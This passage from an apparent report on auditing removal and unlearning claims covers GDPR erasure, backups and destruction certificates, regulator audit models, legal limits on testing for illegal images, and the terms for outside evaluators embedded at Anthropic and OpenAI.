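Backups are often the hardest place to erase a single person's data. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports on a 2025 investigation in which 32 European privacy regulators gathered answers from 764 organisations. Half of the responding regulators had concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for them and waited for newer backups to overwrite the old ones. Others said they couldn't change part of a backup without damaging the rest.

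The EDPB accepts that editing a backup isn't always advisable, because the organisation may need an intact copy after an attack. In that case, the organisation should keep a record of deletion requests and apply them again if it restores the backup. An auditor can test this by creating a fictional customer, waiting for a backup, requesting deletion and then asking the organisation to restore the backup on an isolated machine. If the fictional customer's data reappears and isn't deleted again, a real customer's data would also remain after a restore.

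A deletion log can show who ran which command and when, but the company being audited usually writes the log, and a command can fail after the log records it. Other logs, such as error reports, may still contain copies of the data a customer wanted deleted. The auditor should also look for processed copies of the training data and for earlier versions of the model saved during training.

### What a certificate of destruction attests

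Companies often hire a contractor to destroy old drives, and the contractor issues a certificate. Data Destruction Inc.'s *NIST SP 800-88 r2* explains that its certificates name the NIST category and section the firm followed. Certificates also usually list the serial numbers, the date and the person responsible.

A data destruction certificate is the contractor's statement that it treated the listed devices in a particular way. It doesn't show that the customer's record was on those devices, or that the company handed over every device that held it. The auditor should compare the serial numbers on the certificate with the company's own inventory, including drives that broke or went back to the manufacturer under warranty.

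A verifier can test erased drives by trying to recover data from a random sample. If she recovers nothing from 60 drives, then by the rule of three she can be about 95% confident that the same methods would recover data from fewer than about 5% of the erased drives. She can't test shredded drives this way, so she needs a witness or a video of their destruction, with the serial numbers visible.

### What regulators accept as proof

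Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, gives people the right to have their data erased, but only on six grounds, such as the company no longer needing the data or the person withdrawing consent. The company can refuse for five kinds of reasons, including freedom of expression and a legal duty to keep the data. One regulator told the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) that the company could lawfully refuse in most of the complaints it handled. An auditor who finds a record that has not been deleted therefore needs to know whether the law required the company to delete it.

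The 2025 investigation rated overall compliance as "average". Some organisations couldn't say how many deletion requests they had rejected. Others said they anonymised data instead of deleting it, but they only masked part of it or replaced names with codes, which doesn't meet the law's requirements. These findings come mostly from questionnaires, and each regulator chose whom to ask, so they show which problems are common but not how many European companies have them.

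The EDPB recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Fines for erasure failures can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Dutch regulator fined one organisation only €6,000 for ignoring removal requests and having no method for handling them.

In the United States, the FTC has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. It alleged that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever, had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts and had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Its 2021 order required the company to delete the deactivated users' photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with biometric information from the app's users.

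Everalbum had to send the FTC written statements, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming each deletion. It had 90 days to delete the models and confirm their deletion. The deletion provisions didn't require a technical test or an outside inspection of the company's servers.

A sworn statement is stronger evidence than a press release, because the person who signs it can face prosecution for lying. But an honest executive can swear to a deletion that an engineer carried out badly. Deleting the whole model avoids the problem Thudi and colleagues identified, since nobody has to work out how much one photograph influenced it. The auditor should still ask for a list of every model that the company built from the deleted one, by fine-tuning it or training on its answers.

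### Copies that nobody declared

Cryptographic proofs, trusted hardware and certificates cover only the data and machines that the company declares. If an employee copied the training data to a laptop before the company made its first commitment, every later proof would still be valid. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a company from secretly passing on its users' data. They think this is unlikely because the data gives the company a commercial advantage. That is a reasonable argument against a deliberate sale, but it doesn't address theft or carelessness.

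An auditor can look for signs of such copies, though a clean search can't rule them out. Transfer logs may show large downloads, former employees may know about old archives, and a fictional customer's details may turn up somewhere they shouldn't.

Published model weights are the clearest case, because the developer knows that other copies exist and can't delete them. If 10,000 people download a model and 99.9% of them delete it when the developer asks, ten people still have copies, and any of them can publish the model again.

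In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator it had helped develop, from its page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The model had been trained on pictures from the LAION dataset. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and a copy was soon available on the same website under another account. Runway could truthfully say that it no longer offered the model there, but inspecting its computers could not have shown that no copies remained elsewhere.

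An auditor can search public websites for exact copies of a withdrawn model by comparing cryptographic hashes of the weight files. This won't find versions that someone has fine-tuned or compressed, or copies on private computers.

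## Choosing who checks and what access they get

Anyone can search public websites for copies of a withdrawn model, but most of the stronger checks need something that only the claimant has, such as the weights, the deleted records or the server logs. The claimant also has the most to lose from a bad result, so it often has less reason than outsiders to report a failure.

### Four kinds of auditor

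| Auditor | Usual access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant | Everything | None | Publishes what it chooses |
| A paid contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Limited, because the claimant pays and can hire someone else next time | Usually depends on the contract |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Strong | Can usually publish findings, but not always the evidence |
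| An outside researcher or journalist | Usually what any customer can see | Strong | Free to publish within the law |

A claimant's own tests can be the most thorough, because a developer, unlike a charity, can afford to train a reference model. But outsiders see only the results the claimant releases, such as X's unsupported figure for the fall in Grok's violations.

Contractors range from small testing groups to very large firms. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic also says, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is hard to judge whether a firm meets that standard if it builds an evaluation business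 alongside the company it evaluates, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. A contractor should also agree on the right to publish before starting work, since a developer may set confidentiality and publication terms, as OpenAI does for its outside testers.

Regulators can demand documents that a claimant would never give a journalist, but legal power doesn't guarantee technical access. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) notes that auditors often can't see a model's internal workings or its original training data.

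Outsiders can still learn a lot from the public side of a service. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett went through the process for reporting intimate images on seven platforms, including Snapchat, Reddit and Google Search. They warn about platforms that hide a reported image only from the person who reported it. An auditor can detect this with a second account. The researchers couldn't measure how common intimate images are on each platform, and the Take It Down Act doesn't require platforms to disclose this in their transparency reports.

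Two auditors make sense for an important claim. One works inside the company with the weights and logs, while the other tests the live service from accounts the company can't trace to an auditor. If the company shows the first auditor a cleaner model than the one it sells, the second might notice.

### When the auditor needs the material itself

Someone who audits a removal often needs a copy of what the claimant removed. Membership inference on a customer's record requires the record, and a before-and-after comparison requires the old model. Each copy gives the material another place to leak from, and copying a customer's record also works against the customer's request to remove it.

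Attackers also target auditors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

An auditor can use hashes to search for a photograph, or to confirm that two parties mean the same forget set, without seeing the contents. But testing whether a model has memorized the contents requires the contents themselves, not their hashes. For this test, the auditor can send her code to a secure machine at the company and receive only the scores, provided that trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof shows that the company ran the code unchanged.

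### Testing for illegal images

A test that shows an AI model can produce images of child sexual abuse may itself be a crime. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that this risk kept British developers from testing their models, so images could be removed only after someone had made them. The government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let "authorised testers" check AI models before release. According to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), the testers would come from the technology industry and child protection charities.

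The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but much of it didn't take effect immediately. The law firm DWF explains in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. The government doesn't appear to have since announced that authorised testing has begun. A charity should therefore get written confirmation that the scheme is in force and covers its staff before it asks a model for such an image.

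The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator that someone has made or adapted to produce these images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In late August, the official text still marked this offence as not in force. The Act includes defences for the regulator Ofcom and people who assist its online safety work, for the security services, and for anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The accused has to prove the defence. These defences wouldn't fully protect a tester, because they apply only to the generator offence, and older laws cover the images themselves.

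The United States appears to have no comparable scheme, and federal law prohibits producing or possessing such images. Harlan and colleagues describe a Senate bill, passed by committee in May 2026, that would require intelligence agencies to vet the AI models they buy for safeguards against sexual images of children and non-consensual images of adults. That requirement would not by itself permit anyone to generate illegal images when testing a model.

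An auditor without legal protection has to use indirect tests, and should take legal advice even on those. An organisation that holds lists of known abuse images can compare the training data with its lists. The developer can also run forbidden requests through its text filter with the image generator disconnected. This shows whether the filter blocks the requests, but not what the model could produce without the filter.

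### The privacy cost of a good audit

Tests for deleted personal data can expose people who never asked for deletion. The proof by Tang and colleagues that auditors face this trade-off includes a formula for its size. It uses three numbers:

- *α* is the chance that the auditor passes a company that carried out only part of the unlearning.
- *α′* is the chance that she fails an honest company.
- *β* measures how well the audit lets her tell whether a particular person's record is still in the training data. It runs from 0, no better than guessing, to 1, certainty.

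For a large training set, and leaving out an error term that shrinks as the set grows,

*β* ≥ min(*κ*, 1) × (1 − *α* − *α′*)

What the auditor learns about the remaining person is at least a fraction *κ* (kappa) of the auditor's success in judging the company. *κ* is higher when that person's record affects the model in much the same way as the deleted records do, because a question that is sensitive to the deleted records is then also sensitive to that person's record.

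For deletions of up to a tenth of a company's data, the researchers put the share at 0.2 or more for the most exposed people, assuming the company skipped the unlearning entirely. If the auditor makes each kind of mistake 5% of the time, *β* is at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. She would then guess correctly whether a record is in the data at least 59% of the time, if it is equally likely to be in or out.

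Catching a company that made most of the change means giving up more privacy, because the signs of cheating are fainter and the auditor needs more information to detect them. In an experiment where the company made 90% of the change, the share for one record reached its maximum of 1. An auditor with the same 5% error rates could then tell whether that record was in the data about 95% of the time.

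Most records are much less exposed than these. The share also falls as the number of deleted records grows, roughly halving when that number quadruples, so a regulator can reduce the risk by auditing deletions in large batches. Limiting the number of queries reduces the leak too, but it makes the audit less accurate.

The formula assumes that the auditor doesn't choose her questions with a particular person in mind. She could design questions that avoid exposing the people who remain, but only if she already knew their data. The proof covers only convex models and audits that rely on a model's answers, so it doesn't apply to cryptographic proofs of the deletion process.

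*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* warns that the people whose data the company deleted are also at risk, so it makes sense to reserve the most sensitive tests for an auditor with a duty of confidentiality.

### How often a regulator should check

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models the auditing of unlearning as a game between a company and a regulator. The company chooses *ε*, the gap between its unlearned model and a reference model. A smaller gap means more thorough unlearning but a less accurate model. The regulator chooses *m*, the number of tests to run, without seeing the company's choice.

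Verification is uncertain because both unlearning and retraining involve chance, so the two procedures can produce similar models. Ignoring false alarms, even the best possible test misses the difference with probability e^(−*ε*). If the tests are independent and the company has to pass all of them,

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−*mε*)

At *ε* = 0.1, one test detects the problem about 10% of the time, and ten tests detect it about 63% of the time.

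A company that fails pays a fine *p* and has to unlearn the data properly. Each test costs the regulator *c*. The regulator wants thorough unlearning, but it also values income from fines. Because its choice is secret, it can't influence *ε* directly, so it runs the number of tests that brings in the most money after costs:

*m* = (1/*ε*) × ln(*pε*/*c*)

If *pε* is no more than *c*, it runs none. Here are the results when the fine is 20 times the cost of a test:

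| Gap left by the company (*ε*) | Tests the regulator runs, on average | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

As more people request deletion, thorough unlearning would lower the model's accuracy more, so the company unlearns less thoroughly. Very poor unlearning is easy to detect, so once requests are numerous enough and fines are high, the regulator can run fewer tests and still catch more violations. Lin and colleagues call this the "unlearning audit paradox". In their simulation, with the fine at 20 times the cost of a test, testing started to fall once deletions passed 4.5% of the training data. When fines are low or requests are few, the regulator should test more as requests increase.

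In this paradox, the regulator saves money by testing less, but that doesn't mean users are better protected. Testing falls because companies are unlearning less thoroughly.

Higher fines improve compliance, but with diminishing returns. In the simulation, most of the improvement came before the fine reached about twice the cost of one test. A very low fine may not cover the cost of testing. In the case described earlier, the Dutch regulator imposed a fine of €6,000. If a test costs €10,000, a regulator imposing that fine would lose money by testing for any gap below about 1.7.

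Lin and colleagues also find that a regulator always does better, by its own measure, if it announces the number of tests in advance. They report an improvement of up to 2,549% over a simpler approach that ignores how the company will respond. But this measure combines fines, costs and the quality of unlearning, so the percentage doesn't show how much deletion improved. If the regulator cares enough about money, announcing the number leads to fewer tests and weaker unlearning.

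Several assumptions make the model's regulator more effective than a real one. Repeated tests of one AI model tend to produce the same errors, so a tenth test usually adds less than the formula predicts. The theoretical model assumes the best possible test, and real tests are weaker. It also assumes that the regulator knows how much accuracy the company loses by unlearning, and that someone else sets the fine.

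The rule that one failed test is enough to fail a company is harsh on honest companies. If each test wrongly fails an honest company 5% of the time, seven independent tests would fail it about 30% of the time. Lin and colleagues ignore false alarms in their main analysis but report that their main conclusions hold when they include them.

They point out that China has steep fines and reduced its required audits in 2025, while the Netherlands and Sweden increased theirs. That fits the model, but governments change audit rules for many reasons. The simulation used a digit-recognition model with 7,850 parameters, so regulators shouldn't use its results to set actual inspection rates.

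### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI started letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. The terms of these arrangements show what an auditor might be able to negotiate, though neither arrangement specifically concerns removal claims.

Anthropic announced in October that it was giving a METR team "employee-like" access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Сизов (2026) reports the redaction terms from Anthropic's statement, in Ukrainian, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

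OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce taking part. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluators may see | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents, for six weeks |
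| What they may publish | Their own assessments, with no company veto | Their own report, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company may have redacted | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What they may say about the limits | Whether they consider a redaction justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

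OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes different terms for six evaluators working at OpenAI for four months, who have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work.

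OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

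The limits on what Transluce could publish would be a serious problem in an audit of unlearning. If OpenAI had made a model unlearn something before releasing it, the version from before the unlearning might exist only inside the company. An evaluator could compare the two versions but couldn't publish the results for the unreleased one, so readers couldn't see how much had changed.

### What to ask for

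An auditor should request the following items in writing before starting. If the claimant refuses one, the auditor should report the refusal and explain which conclusions it weakens.

1. The original model and the changed one. The original should come with any hash of its weights that the company recorded before the removal request. For a platform, the equivalent is a record of where each item was before the removal.
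2. The forget set, or hashes of it. Hashes are enough for searching storage, but not for testing a model.
3. Version records. These should list every model that trained on the removed data, every model that the company built from one of those, and the dates when each was in use.
4. A change log that covers filters and instructions as well as weights. A new filter with no change to the weights means suppression, not removal.
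5. A link between the tested system and the deployed one. OpenAI points out that the software around a model can change its performance, so matching weights aren't enough. Attestation is one such link. Comparing the live service's answers with the tested model's is a weaker one.
6. Permission to return unannounced. A company can loosen a filter, restore an old backup or replace the model the day after a successful audit. A regulator that follows Lin and colleagues' advice can announce how many tests it will run each year and still keep the dates secret.
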